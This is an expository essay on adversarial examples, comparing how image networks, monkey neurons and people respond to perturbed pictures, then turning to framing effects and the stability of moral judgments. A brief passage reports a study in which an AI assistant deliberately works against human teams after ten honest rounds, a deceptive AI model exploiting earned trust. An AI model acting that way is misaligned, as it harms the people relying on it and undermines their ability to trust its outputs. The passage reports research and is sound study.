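One of the patterns contains a fluorescent orange curve, and the network labels it "volcano" with more than 99 percent confidence. Suppose a woman sees only an orange curve. If her choices are volcano, penguin, baseball and computer keyboard, she can rule out the last three because none of them glows orange. She will choose the same label as the network without seeing a volcano in the image.

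If her choices are instead volcano, lighter, missile and table lamp, she sees exactly what she saw before but can't rule any of them out, because any of them could have a bright orange curve in it. She will then match the machine one time in four.

In general, if she can cross out k of the three wrong labels, her chance of matching the machine is 1/(4 − k).

Dujmović and colleagues ran this comparison with ten of the patterns. A hundred people chose between the network's label and three random ones, and they matched the network 49.8 percent of the time. That is about what they would score if they could always rule out two wrong labels and then guessed between the remaining two. Another hundred people chose between the network's label and three others that shared some visible feature with the picture, as in the second list. They matched the network 28.5 percent of the time, when guessing would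 give 25 percent. The network had picked its label with over 99 percent confidence from a thousand labels that included all these alternatives.

*Humans cannot decipher adversarial images*, a 2019 conference paper by Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, had already reported the figure of 28.5 percent, so it counts as one result. The figure is slightly but reliably above chance.

Zhou and Firestone had the same worry. In their first experiment, people might have preferred "bagel" to "pinwheel" for the golden blob just because bagels are golden, so in the second they offered the network's own second choice, "pretzel". People still tended to choose "bagel", and Zhou and Firestone concluded that people were responding to something deeper than colour. But when a network has 99 percent confidence in its first choice, at most 1 percent is left for its second, and that second choice may not be the label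 a person would find hardest to reject.

### Other pictures with the same label

If people and networks shared an idea of what a tiled roof looks like, people should recognize most of the patterns that a network calls "tile roof". Dujmović and colleagues used five evolved patterns for each of ten labels. They asked 100 people which of the five looked most and least like the labeled object. They then showed the most similar patterns to one new group and the least similar to another, and asked both groups to choose between the network's label and random wrong ones. The first group often agreed with the network. The second agreed less often than chance, although the network was equally confident about both sets. For "tile roof", agreement was 75 percent with one pattern and about 17 percent with another.

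Dujmović and colleagues also tested people on patterns evolved to fool a network that reads handwritten digits. People chose the same digit as the network 13.5 percent of the time for the regular patterns and 10.4 percent for the noisy ones. With ten possible answers, chance is 10 percent. The first figure is slightly higher, but the researchers point out that people chose 0 and 1 unusually often. After allowing for that habit, the match was 10.2 percent on 16 of the 20 patterns.

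The fourth experiment used new static images, made by adjusting random pixels until a network reached 99 percent confidence in some label. People saw three of these images beside five photographs of, for example, a robin, and had to pick the image the network had labelled a robin. They did no better than chance with images made for either of two networks, and there was no single image that they matched reliably more often than chance. This is the cleanest negative result in the dispute, because it doesn't depend on anyone's choice of plausible wrong labels.

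Other networks may also fail to recognize a picture made for one network, so Dujmović and colleagues collected 20 patterns on which at least nine of ten networks agreed. People chose the networks' label more often than chance when the wrong labels were random, but slightly less often than chance when the wrong labels were based on suggestions from 20 other people. Labels that people have proposed for a picture are bound to be hard to beat, so the second result shows only that the networks' label was not the one people found most natural, not that it made no sense to them.

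Zhou and Firestone had guessed that people will tend to see a resemblance to the target when the noise is visible and the picture fools several good networks from several angles. These 20 patterns fit that guess if "resemblance" means that the target does better than a random label, but not if it has to do better than the obvious alternatives.

### The exchange between the authors

*eLife* published *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* with its reviews, one of them signed by Firestone. He thought the draft had attacked a claim he never made. He said that he and Zhou had only set out to refute the claim that fooling images are "totally unrecognizable", and that even the new averages refuted it. He added that Nguyen had since written to say that the phrase "might have been an overstatement".

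Dujmović and colleagues replied that Nguyen's paper claimed only that it is *possible* to produce unrecognizable pictures, and mentioned that some make sense once you know the label. They also quoted stronger statements from Zhou and Firestone's 2019 paper, such as "surprisingly universal agreement". Dujmović and colleagues have the better case on the wording. Firestone said that he and Zhou had always thought people were making educated guesses from superficial features, but their paper raises that possibility to test it, and then reports that people "can appreciate deeper features". Its discussion section is more cautious and says that people may just have been picking whichever label fitted best.

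Firestone did persuade the authors to drop the phrase "statistically unsound" and to stop saying that it was "easy" to generate pictures with no agreement. He had also accused them of double-dipping, because they chose rival labels that looked right to them and then found that other people agreed. They acknowledged this risk. They added the poll of 100 people and the experiment with ten networks in response to the reviewers.

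The two sides still disagreed on other points. People had matched the network more often than chance on 27 of the 48 patterns, which Dujmović and colleagues called "a subset" and Firestone called most of them. Firestone also objected to labelling one pattern "lesser panda", because many people don't know that name. He predicted that people would have chosen "red panda", because the picture has a red patch in the middle. Dujmović and colleagues replied that choosing a label because of a red patch was exactly what they had been describing.

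Firestone accepted that people couldn't decipher the new static, but he suspected that the limits of human eyesight were the reason. A camera image can contain differences too fine for a person to see, and some perturbations are too small to change any pixel on a monitor. If people can't see a pattern, their failure to name it is little evidence about their concepts. Dujmović and colleagues doubt that this is the main explanation. The same algorithm made both the tile roof that people could name and the one they couldn't, and networks also fail when an object's colour is changed or it is turned to an odd angle, which anyone can see. Neither point fully answers Firestone's objection about the static, which was made by a different method.

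Firestone can still argue that people given a short list of labels often do better than chance at picking the network's label, across several kinds of attack. Dujmović and colleagues can argue that the agreement is mostly weak, that a cue such as colour could produce much of it, and that some images networks label with near certainty mean nothing to people.

### Predicting a mistake and making one

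In seven of the eight experiments, people were predicting how the network would label a picture. Even perfect agreement with the network would not have meant that the pictures fooled anyone, just as a parent can predict that a toddler will call the neighbour's cat a dog without being confused about cats. This is clearest with the digits, where people had to choose among the nine digits that the picture did *not* show.

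Experiment 3b came closest to testing whether people make the network's mistake. Participants were asked "What is this?", with no mention of a machine, and chose the network's label about 10 percent of the time. But they were told to say which label they would pick if they had to, and the 48 labels did not include "none of these". Zhou and Firestone think it unlikely that people truly recognized most of the pictures. They distinguish looking *like* something from looking *to be* that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for a dog, and similarly the golden blob looks more like a bagel than like a roof.

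A network of this kind can't express that difference, since it too has to choose from a fixed list. Firestone has since emphasized such gaps between competence and performance. The network's high confidence may also be misleading. A network turns its scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax, which raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. With two labels, a five-point lead gives the higher-scoring label a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻⁵), or 99.3 percent. Zhou and Firestone suggest that people's votes might look just as confident if put through the same formula.

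That could explain why the network's confidence is as high as 99.6 percent, but only if one label was already ahead of the others. People choosing between volcano, lighter, missile and table lamp barely favored any one label. When Dujmović and colleagues asked people how sure they were of their answers, their ratings were far below the network's.

Choosing "bagel" for the blob is no more a mistake than choosing between the two omelettes was, so these experiments add no human errors to the human-error reply. They do affect how to judge the network. If "bagel" is the best answer available to a person who must choose, it is hard to count the same answer as the network's mistake. This reasoning applies to the blob and the chainlink fence, but not to the static in which nobody could find the robin.

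## Attacks designed for people and monkeys

Researchers routinely attack networks directly, but people have faced only transferred attacks, as in the experiments with briefly shown photographs. Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that adversarial perturbations disrupt recognition far more in machines than in people. That is true of the perturbations they used, but those were all generated using machines.

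The difference matters because a person's susceptibility is the largest change in their answers that any perturbation of the permitted size can cause. Researchers try only a few of these perturbations, so every measurement of people is a lower bound. A weak effect may mean that people are hard to mislead, or only that nobody has found the right perturbation. Trying perturbations at random won't settle the matter, because a colour picture of ordinary size has some 150,000 brightness values and the harmful combinations are rare.

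The largest effect found so far is only a lower bound on how much altered images can mislead people, so it doesn't by itself support the human-error reply. If that effect is 5 percent, the true maximum could be 6 percent or 95 percent. Anyone who thinks people are as brittle as networks still has to find images that fool people as often.

### A stand-in for a monkey's visual cortex

Researchers can get closer to a direct attack by recording from a brain, training a network to predict the recordings, and attacking that network. They have done this with macaques, in which they can implant electrodes in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing where neurons respond to things such as faces and objects.

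In *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020) recorded 22 neurons that respond to faces in one monkey while it looked at about 1,000 pictures. They fitted a network to predict each neuron's response to any picture, then adjusted the pixels in photographs of human faces until the predicted responses resembled the recorded responses to monkey faces. The main quantity they minimized was ‖M(x) − P‖², where M(x) is the predicted pattern of responses to picture x and P is the average recorded pattern for monkey faces.

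The stand-in was a rough approximation. Yuan and colleagues say in one place that it explained about 40 percent of the variance, but in another they report a correlation of 0.4, which would ordinarily mean it explained 16 percent.

To test whether the attack worked on real neurons, the researchers trained a classifier to tell human faces from monkey faces using only neural activity recorded from two monkeys. It was about 98 percent accurate on ordinary faces. At the largest perturbation, it classified 19 percent of the altered human faces as monkeys. When the researchers instead altered the faces using a network trained to translate human faces into monkey faces, the figure was 21 percent. But it was still 16 percent when they flipped those perturbations upside down, so the exact placement of the perturbations may have contributed little to that result.

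The same pictures had a larger measured effect on people, even though they were designed with monkey neurons. Online participants saw each face for a second or more, with no mask afterwards, and said whether it was human or monkey. They called 64 percent of the most strongly altered human faces monkeys, compared with only 14 percent for the most effective untargeted distortion. The result for people isn't comparable with the one for neurons, which came from a classifier's reading of a small sample of neurons, whereas people answered using their whole visual system.

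Yuan and colleagues also estimated how large a perturbation had to be to succeed half the time, measuring size as the average squared change per pixel. Turning a human face into a monkey took 750 for people and 2.1 for the networks. They describe the thresholds for networks as over 100 times lower, which is correct but depends on the squaring. In ordinary brightness levels, the typical change to a pixel was about 27 for people and 1.4 for networks, a ratio of 19. From monkey to human, the ratio was about 11. Yuan and colleagues add that the ratio they report is probably too high, because they could optimize pictures for networks much more easily than for primates.

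In one test, it took a smaller change to fool people than to fool the networks. Yuan and colleagues altered pictures of random noise and estimated that people would see a face half the time at a perturbation of about 70, while the networks needed 5,310. Blending in a faint photograph of a face was enough for people, who are quick to see faces in anything. But the networks had a harder task, because they had to rank "human face" above a thousand other labels, while people only had to say whether there was a face.

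### What one neuron's response says about the animal

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, used much smaller changes and a stand-in that improved from day to day. They limited the total change to a picture rather than the change to any one pixel. To measure the total, they squared the change to every colour value, on a scale of 0 to 1, added the squares and took the square root. A limit of 1 is too small to turn even one black pixel white, because changing all three of its colour values from 0 to 1 gives a total of √3, or about 1.73. Spread evenly over the picture, a total of 1 changes each value by about two-thirds of a level on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

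They recorded from 21 sites in the inferior temporal cortex, where each electrode picks up a few neighbouring neurons. For each site they looked for the perturbation that changed its response most:

s(x, ε) = max |r(x) − r(x + δ)|, over all δ with a total change of at most ε

Here r(x) is the site's response to picture x. They averaged s over many pictures and divided by the standard deviation of the site's responses to ordinary pictures. The division puts a neuron's spikes per second and an artificial unit's arbitrary output on the same scale.

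The experiment ran for six days. After each session, Guo and colleagues retrained the stand-in on the day's recordings, including the responses to attacked pictures, and used it to design the next day's attacks. Between the second day and the sixth, the effect of the smallest perturbations grew 2.7 times. If the experiment had ended on the second day, the same neurons would have looked much more robust, so the measured effect of the attacks is only a lower bound on how sensitive the neurons are.

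By the last day, the monkey's neurons were still about ten times less sensitive than the units of a standard network. But they were slightly more sensitive than the units of two networks that had been adversarially trained, meaning trained on attacked pictures with the correct labels. The neurons' measured sensitivity is a lower bound, because Guo and colleagues attacked the artificial units directly but the neurons only through a stand-in. A better attack could only make the neurons look more fragile, which strengthens the comparison with the adversarially trained networks.

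Small changes to a picture could also override a neuron's preference for some categories over others. On average, a budget of about 4 made a site respond to a picture from its least preferred category as strongly as it did to its favourite. At a budget of 10, the sites fired about 310 times a second, compared with 216 for ordinary pictures of their favourite category. Yet the altered pictures didn't usually look like that category.

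The experiment does not show that the monkey saw something else, because it only had to keep its eyes on the screen, not identify the pictures. Guo and colleagues also asked 50 people whether two briefly shown pictures were identical. The participants noticed perturbations with a budget of 1 only 51 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50 percent. The monkey's neurons therefore responded to changes that people could barely detect, if at all.

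Vision can be robust even if individual neurons are fragile. Suppose the brain decided whether something was a dog by averaging 100 neurons. A perturbation that moves one of them by a standard deviation moves the average by a hundredth of that, unless it also moves the others in the same direction. Guo and colleagues designed each picture to target a single site. Neurons are also noisy, and *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) reports that adding similar noise to artificial networks makes them more robust. The noise makes a network's internal responses to clean and attacked pictures overlap, so a small shift is harder to distinguish from ordinary variation.

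But artificial classifiers also combine many units, and a direct attack can still move enough of them together to change the label. Guo and colleagues leave open whether a later stage in the brain corrects the errors or primate vision is less robust than people usually assume. Recordings from single sites can't distinguish between these possibilities, and they are even weaker evidence about moral concepts.

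### Changing what people report

Two members of that team, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo, soon tested what people reported seeing. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, reasoned that if adversarially trained networks resemble the primate visual system, pictures that fool those networks should also fool people. They made the pictures without using brain recordings. As in earlier experiments, the attack was transferred from networks to people, but these networks were a better stand-in for the primate visual system than the standard ones used before.

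Gaziv and colleagues recruited 119 people online. Each picture appeared for a fifth of a second with no mask, and people then chose among nine animal categories, such as dog, frog, crab and insect. The total-change budget went up to 50, but they concentrated on budgets of 30 or less. For comparison, two unrelated photographs typically differed by about 130, and random noise with a budget of 30 doesn't stop people recognizing what a picture shows.

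At a perturbation budget of 30, about 90 percent of people's answers no longer matched the original animal. When the researchers aimed for a particular wrong animal, people chose it 60 percent of the time, compared with about 11 percent for guessing. Perturbations from a standard network had almost no effect at the same budget, and blending in a photograph of the target animal didn't work either. The effect hardly changed across viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so it doesn't depend on a very brief glimpse, though even 800 milliseconds is a limited viewing time.

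The table compares these results with those of the first experiment on people. It expresses each budget as the amount each brightness value would change if the total change were spread evenly over the picture.

| Study | What the pictures were optimized on | Size of the change, on the scale of 0 to 255 | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsayed and colleagues | Ten standard networks | 32 | 4 to 9 more errors per hundred than with flipped perturbations |
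| Yuan and colleagues | A model of 22 monkey neurons | 28 | 64 percent of altered human faces called monkeys |
| Gaziv and colleagues | An adversarially trained network | 20 | About 90 percent of answers changed, 60 percent to the chosen target |

The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but the smallest perturbations had some of the largest effects. Between 2018 and 2023, researchers found better stand-ins for human vision, and the earlier estimate of its fragility turned out to be far too low for the worst case.

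People were still harder to disrupt than the networks. They typically needed about twice the perturbation that caused the same disruption in a second adversarially trained network, which had not been used to make the pictures. Gaziv and colleagues call their figures lower bounds.

### Whether the picture still shows the original animal

A changed answer is an error only if the right answer has stayed the same. A budget of 30 is small compared with the distance between two photographs, but an attacker can use it to make a large change in one area. Squared changes add up over the picture, so replacing a fraction f of one typical photograph with part of another takes a change of about 130 × √f. A budget of 30 therefore allows an f of (30/130)², or about 5 percent. In a picture 224 pixels wide and high, that is a patch about 52 pixels on each side. People can recognize animals in CIFAR-10 pictures,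 which are only 32 pixels wide, so the patch could contain a recognizable animal.

Guo and colleagues, citing work by Tramèr and others, had also objected to earlier experiments on the grounds that anybody can fool people with a budget above 20 by pasting in the target object, without any model of vision. By that standard, a budget of 30 is too high. The blending test doesn't address this objection, because it spread the target faintly over the whole picture instead of pasting it in. People could also pick only one of the nine animals, so a person who saw a dog's face worked into the body of a fish could not report seeing both.

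Gaziv and colleagues can reply that they did not make their pictures by pasting and that the effect began at much smaller budgets. People chose the target 10 percent of the time at a budget of about 9, while blending needed a budget of 47 to reach the same rate. This difference shows that the method is efficient, but it doesn't establish whether a person who answers "dog" at a budget of 30 has made a mistake.

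Bartoldson and colleagues had the same difficulty with their CIFAR-10 pictures and tried to measure it. Their network, trained to resist attack, classified 73.71 percent of the pictures correctly under attack. To estimate human accuracy, they assumed that people would get all of those right and added the remaining pictures that their three raters could still label, which gave 90.46 percent. When they removed the 727 pictures that no longer seemed to fit their original labels, the figures rose to 79.49 percent for the network and 96.46 percent for people.

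| | All 10,000 pictures | Without the 727 |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| People (estimate) | 90.46% | 96.46% |
| Gap | 16.75 points | 16.97 points |

Removing the doubtful pictures therefore doesn't narrow the gap. Those pictures help explain why people don't reach 100 percent, but not why the network does worse than people. Human accuracy was also bound to rise, because the team chose which pictures to discard partly by whether the raters could label them.

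The gap comes from an unequal test, since the attack had full access to the network and none to the people. Bartoldson and colleagues warn that their human figures don't show how people would do if an attack were designed against them. For a fairer comparison, they also gave the pictures to GPT-4, a general-purpose OpenAI model that, like the people, had played no part in making them. On the same assumption about the easy pictures, its accuracy would be 85.31 percent, about five points below the human estimate. But on the 2,629 hard pictures, it got 44 percent right and people got about 64, so a clear difference remains even when both face an attack designed for another network.

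The doubtful pictures matter less to the argument from brittleness than they first seem to. When people and adversarially trained networks give the same new answer, they are either both right or both wrong, so the picture gives no reason to credit people with a concept that these networks lack. Only network failures on image changes so small that people notice little or nothing could still give such a reason.

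### Networks under direct attack today

Those failures persist. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, tested a standard network that labels 94.78 percent of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly but got none right under direct attack at an epsilon of 8. Adversarial training helps a great deal, as the 73.71 percent shows, but Bartoldson and colleagues predicted in 2024 that larger networks and more data would raise accuracy to about 90 percent at most. They estimated that matching people would need about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips then available. That forecast assumes the training methods of the time.

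Salvatore and colleagues trace the failures to the number of pictures a network classifies as a given object, such as a cat. They started from random noise and adjusted it until the network assigned it to the chosen class with more than 90 percent confidence. They repeated this many times and measured how many independent directions the pictures varied in. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 brightness values, so it can vary in at most 3,072 directions. The pictures the standard network classified as cats varied in about 3,060, while real photographs of cats varied in only 10 to 20.

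Their explanation of the fragility is geometrical. For a simplified set of pictures shaped like an ellipsoid, with d dimensions in a space of D, the expected squared distance from a random picture to the set is roughly

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the typical radius of the ellipsoid. Each missing dimension adds a sixth to the squared distance. With D at 3,072 and few dimensions in the set, the result is about 500, nearly as far as one random picture from another. When the set fills nearly every dimension, the distance falls to about 50. So if "cat" takes up most of the space, every photograph of a dog has a "cat" close by. Across 18 networks, those with smaller sets were more robust, though even the most robust accepted far more than the photographs would suggest.

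The pattern also holds for CLIP, which learns from pictures paired with captions instead of fixed labels. Ordinary photographs typically score about 0.3 for their match to a caption such as "an image of a cat". Salvatore and colleagues easily found pictures that scored 0.6. They found just as wide a range of such pictures for a caption of random letters.

The comparison with people has the same weakness as the others. Salvatore and colleagues searched for anything a network would accept, but for people they measured only a collection of photographs. People also accept cartoon cats, embroidered cats and cats behind a dirty window, and nobody has searched for the strangest picture that a person would confidently call a cat. The true human figure must be higher than 20. It seems unlikely to approach 3,060, since people could not find the robin in static that a network labelled "robin". Salvatore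 and colleagues rate human vision as far more robust than any network, but then fall back on the weaker claim that what fools a network doesn't fool a person.

### Steering choices in a simple game

The same method works on decisions. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, first trained a network to imitate 484 people playing a game in which they repeatedly chose between two squares and sometimes won a smiley face. They then trained a second program, the adversary, to steer that network towards one of the squares. The adversary set which squares would give a reward before each choice. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the game, so it couldn't just reward one square more often.

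Then 157 new people played against the adversary. They chose the target square 70 percent of the time, though the equal reward totals might suggest an even split. The adversary had reached 76.4 percent against the imitation, so it lost some of its advantage with real people. Dezfouli and colleagues report that the approach also worked in a test where people had to hold back a response and in a game where they exchanged money. In the money game, one version of the adversary pushed people towards a fair outcome.

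The adversary put rewards on the target square when people were likely to choose it, and used up the other square's rewards when people were unlikely to choose that one. Suppose someone chooses the left square 70 times and wins 20 times, and chooses the right square 30 times and wins 5 times. They have won on 29 percent of their left choices and 17 percent of their right choices. Both squares held 25 rewards, but players could not see the rewards they missed, so preferring the left is a sensible response to what this person has seen.

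Here the adversary changed the evidence and people followed it, whereas nothing relevant to the label had changed in the case of the altered bear. *Learning to Lie (2025)* describes a similar attack on 25 teams of people working with an AI assistant that began working against them after ten honest rounds. The teams scored lower than their first ten rounds had predicted, although the result was statistically clear for only one of the two kinds of attacker. A team that trusted the assistant because of its good record misjudged the assistant, but may have understood the questions perfectly well.

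Persuasion raises the same doubt more strongly. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), which covers 18,978 conversations, AI systems changed people's minds more effectively than champion debaters did, apparently because they supplied more information faster. If that information was true and relevant, the people who changed their minds were responding to reasons, which is not a sign of brittleness.

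## How far wording and order change people's moral judgments

Experiments on framing try to change how moral cases are presented without changing the facts. A researcher describes one case in two ways, or puts several cases in two orders, and gives each version to a different group. If the groups are otherwise alike, a reliable difference between their answers must come from the presentation.

### The designs and their wording

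In the 1981 disease problem, one group read, "If Program A is adopted, 200 people will be saved." The other read, "If Program C is adopted, 400 people will die." Both groups then chose between that option and a gamble by answering, "Which of the two programs would you favor?" Because this question is about preference and doesn't mention right or wrong, philosophers disagree about whether the 50-point gap between the groups concerns moral judgment.

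Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, tested the effect of wording in trolley cases. In the best-known case, Switch, a runaway trolley is heading for five workmen, and someone can pull a lever to send it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. People were more likely to agree with pulling the lever when it was described as saving the five than when it was described as killing the one. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, points out that readers of both versions knew five people would live and one would die if the lever was pulled.

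Petrinovich and O'Neill also varied the order of the cases. Order affected the answers when all the cases involved the same kind of dilemma, but had no major effect in two other series. They concluded that the effects "were not always large nor did they always appear".

To test whether order matters, researchers usually give half the participants case A before case B and the other half B before A. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) have used this design with both philosophers and other people. Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron used it in 1996 with a story about a used car. Nick is selling Kathy a 1984 Mazda with 40,000 miles on it, and he knows that a third of the cars built that year break down at 50,000. When she asks which year had the fault, he says 1983. Participants rated how immoral this was if Kathy was a stranger, an acquaintance or a friend. Among those who read about the stranger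 first, 88 percent rated the lie to a friend as worse than the lie to a stranger, compared with only 66 percent of those who read about the friend first. Someone who has just condemned lying to a friend may be reluctant to judge the same lie to a stranger less harshly.

The table gives some of the many such results that Demaree-Cotton collected. In Footbridge, the only way to save the five people is to push a very large man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Run Over is another variant of the trolley problem.

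| Judgment | One order | The other order | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| An act is morally worse than an omission | 80%, omission first | 50%, act first | 30 points |
| Turning the trolley in Switch is acceptable | 94%, Switch first | 78%, Footbridge first | 16 points |
| Turning the trolley in Switch is obligatory | 34%, Switch first | 11%, Footbridge first | 23 points |
| Pushing the man in Footbridge is acceptable | 46%, Switch first | 48%, Footbridge first | No reliable difference |
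| Nobody should turn the trolley in Run Over | 32%, most acceptable case first | 72%, least acceptable case first | 40 points |

The 40-point gap comes from an experiment with only 25 people per order, so the true gap could be much smaller. People who have just considered pushing the man in Footbridge are less willing to approve of pulling the lever, but people who have just approved of pulling the lever are no more willing to push the man.

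Researchers also vary the question itself. O'Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong (2010), in *Wording effects in moral judgments*, asked people about 15 stories using one of four adjectives: "wrong", "inappropriate", "forbidden" or "blameworthy". *It's not right but it's permitted*, a later study of the same issue, describes the effect they found as small. Even a large effect would have been weak evidence of inconsistency, because these adjectives don't mean quite the same thing. A person can consistently think an act is wrong but nobody should be blamed for it.

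### What 146 experiments add up to

In *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021) combined 146 experiments from 109 articles, with 49,564 participants in total. They included only experiments in which one version described the options by their good outcomes and the other by their bad ones, with the same expected result in both. They did not cover changes of order.

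Every result was converted to Cohen's d so that experiments using different scales could be compared. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much answers vary within a group. Across the experiments that compared separate groups, the average d was 0.50, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.44 to 0.57. Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

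The average framing effect was similar for students (0.52) and other people (0.46), and was 0.50 both online and in person. It was 0.51 when lives were at stake and 0.43 when they weren't, a difference that could be due to chance. But results varied much more between studies than sampling error would explain. McDonald and colleagues estimated the variance of the true effects at 0.10, a standard deviation of about 0.3. With an overall average of 0.50, the effect probably ranges from almost zero in some scenarios to twice the average in others.

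Most of the evidence concerns one story. Of the 243 results that McDonald and colleagues sorted by scenario, 116 came from the original disease problem and 91 from adaptations that changed, for example, the number of lives at stake or the type of catastrophe. Only 36 came from other scenarios, including trolley problems. The average effect was 0.55 for the original problem and 0.53 for the adaptations. The adaptations and other scenarios together averaged 0.46, so the 36 results from other scenarios must average around 0.3. This arithmetic is rough because it ignores the greater weight the analysis gives to precise studies, but it suggests that framing effects in other moral cases are weaker than the overall average.

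The headline figure is probably too high even for the disease problem. Journals are more likely to publish a small study if it finds a large effect, and the data included noticeably few small studies with weak effects. McDonald and colleagues also found a cluster of results that only just reached statistical significance, which they suspect comes from journals' choices or from researchers adjusting their analyses. They used a standard correction that adds hypothetical missing studies until the results are symmetrical around the average. It added 93 studies and lowered the estimate to 0.22, with an interval from 0.16 to 0.28.

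The correction assumes that missing studies cause the asymmetry. But small studies can also find larger effects for legitimate reasons, such as a researcher with few participants choosing a scenario known to work well. The true average could therefore be above 0.22. It seems unlikely to be zero, since the whole corrected interval is well above zero.

### From standard deviations to answers

Neither 0.50 nor 0.22 says how many people agree with an option, but a simple model can translate them. Suppose people are inclined towards an option to different degrees, and that these inclinations follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A person agrees if their inclination is above a fixed threshold, and a change of wording moves the whole curve by d. If the threshold lies halfway between the two positions of the curve, the shares who agree are

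Φ(−d/2) and Φ(d/2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x.

For d = 0.50, about 40 percent of people agree under one wording and 60 percent under the other, a gap of 20 points. For d = 0.22, the shares are about 46 and 54 percent, a gap of about 9 points. These are the largest gaps the model allows for these values of d, because the threshold is where the most people are close to it. If 90 percent agree under the more favourable wording, agreement under the other falls only to 78 percent for d = 0.50 and 86 percent for d = 0.22.

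On the same model, the original disease problem result of 72 against 22 percent corresponds to a d of about 1.4. Later experiments with the same problem averaged 0.55, or roughly 61 against 39 percent, before any correction for publication bias. The effect has therefore replicated many times, but at less than half its original size. The original 50-point gap is an unusually strong result to use as evidence of how easily wording sways people.

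### Why comparing groups cannot show who would change

Suppose 40 percent of one group approve of an act and 60 percent of another group approve of it under a different wording. Then at least 20 percent of people are sensitive to the wording. In the minimum case, 40 percent would approve under either wording, 40 percent would disapprove under either, and 20 percent would approve only under the second.

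But the groups would show the same 20-point gap if 40 in every 100 people approved only under the first wording and the other 60 approved only under the second. Everyone would then change their answer between wordings, and most of the changes would cancel out.

If shares p and q of the two groups approve, the share of people who would change their answer lies between |p − q| and the smaller of p + q and 2 − p − q. This range is 50 to 94 percent for the 1981 disease problem and 22 to 46 percent for Nick's Mazda. For pushing the man in Footbridge, where order made no reliable difference, it is 2 to 94 percent. Finding no difference between groups therefore doesn't show that everyone would keep their answer.

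The upper limits are unlikely, since they require as many people as possible to react to the wording in opposite ways. But the true figure will usually be above the lower limit, because some people change their answers in the unexpected direction, if only by chance.

Comparing groups also can't distinguish a few very suggestible people from many slightly suggestible ones. The groups differ by the same amount whether one person in five always follows the wording or everyone follows it one time in five.

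### Giving both versions to the same people

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue in *Moral framing effects within subjects* that group comparisons alone can neither measure the extent of framing effects accurately nor settle whether those effects make moral judgments unreliable. So they tested four types of moral framing effect in a within-subject experiment, in which each person judges both versions of a scenario. They concluded that their results strengthen the case that framing effects make moral judgments unreliable.

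They also wrote that all earlier research on moral framing had compared separate groups. That seems to conflict with the meta-analysis Sinnott-Armstrong co-wrote, which includes 19 articles in which the same people saw both versions. The discrepancy may come from different definitions of moral judgment.

In those 19 articles, the average d was 0.67, which isn't on the same scale as the 0.50. In a comparison of groups, d is the average shift divided by how much people's answers differ from one another, while in a within-subject experiment it is the average shift divided by how much people's *shifts* differ. If people's two answers correlate at r, the second divisor is √(2(1 − r)) times the first. With an r of 0.66, which is typical for people who judge the same dilemma twice, a d of 0.50 between groups becomes 0.61 within subjects. The same shift would therefore produce roughly these two averages.

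In a within-subject experiment, someone who recognizes the second version of a dilemma may repeat their earlier answer to look consistent, which would hide part of the effect. People may also change their answers for reasons unrelated to the wording, and researchers have to ask the identical question twice to measure how often this happens.

### Asking the identical question a week later

*The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, a survey of this research posted on an online forum, describes the simplest case of unreliable judgment as giving different verdicts on the same proposition. Few researchers have measured how often this happens. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, knew of only one earlier study that had tried to measure it.

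In one study, 288 people judged six dilemmas, then judged them again six to eight days later. In each dilemma, an agent could cause one death to save five people. The dilemmas included Footbridge; Gas, in which a visitor to a chemical plant could divert poisonous gas from a room with five workers into a room with one; and Transplant, in which a surgeon could kill a patient and use the organs to save five others. Participants answered on a seven-point scale from "Definitely should do it" to "Definitely should not do it", with "Neither" in the middle. Each person saw the dilemmas in the same order both times. Only the characters' names changed, to make people less likely to remember their earlier answers.

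| What happened to an answer after a week | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| It changed by at least one point | 49% |
| It crossed to the other side of the midpoint | 14% |
| It moved onto or off the midpoint | About 11% |

The first row includes the second and third. People therefore disagreed with themselves on about one answer in seven of these dilemmas, counting only full reversals, or about one in four, counting moves to or from "Neither" as well. The reversals averaged 3.6 points on a scale whose ends are six points apart, so they weren't mostly small steps by people near the middle.

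The reversals were spread over many people. Forty-six percent of participants never reversed an answer, 33 percent reversed one, 16 percent reversed two, and about 5 percent reversed three or more.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked the same people a third time, to check whether they had thought about the dilemmas during the week and changed their minds for good reasons. The final sample had 241 people. Those who had changed an answer once were more likely than others to change it again, though a considered change of mind ought to last. Only 16 percent said that thinking or talking about the dilemmas had changed their mind about any of them, and these people accounted for less than a fifth of the reversals.

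Carelessness may explain some of the instability. Participants earned a dollar per session, and 68 of the 356 who returned for the second session failed an attention check. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong excluded them, but a person can pass one such check and still misread a dilemma. The researchers accept that judgments may be steadier in real life than in an online survey.

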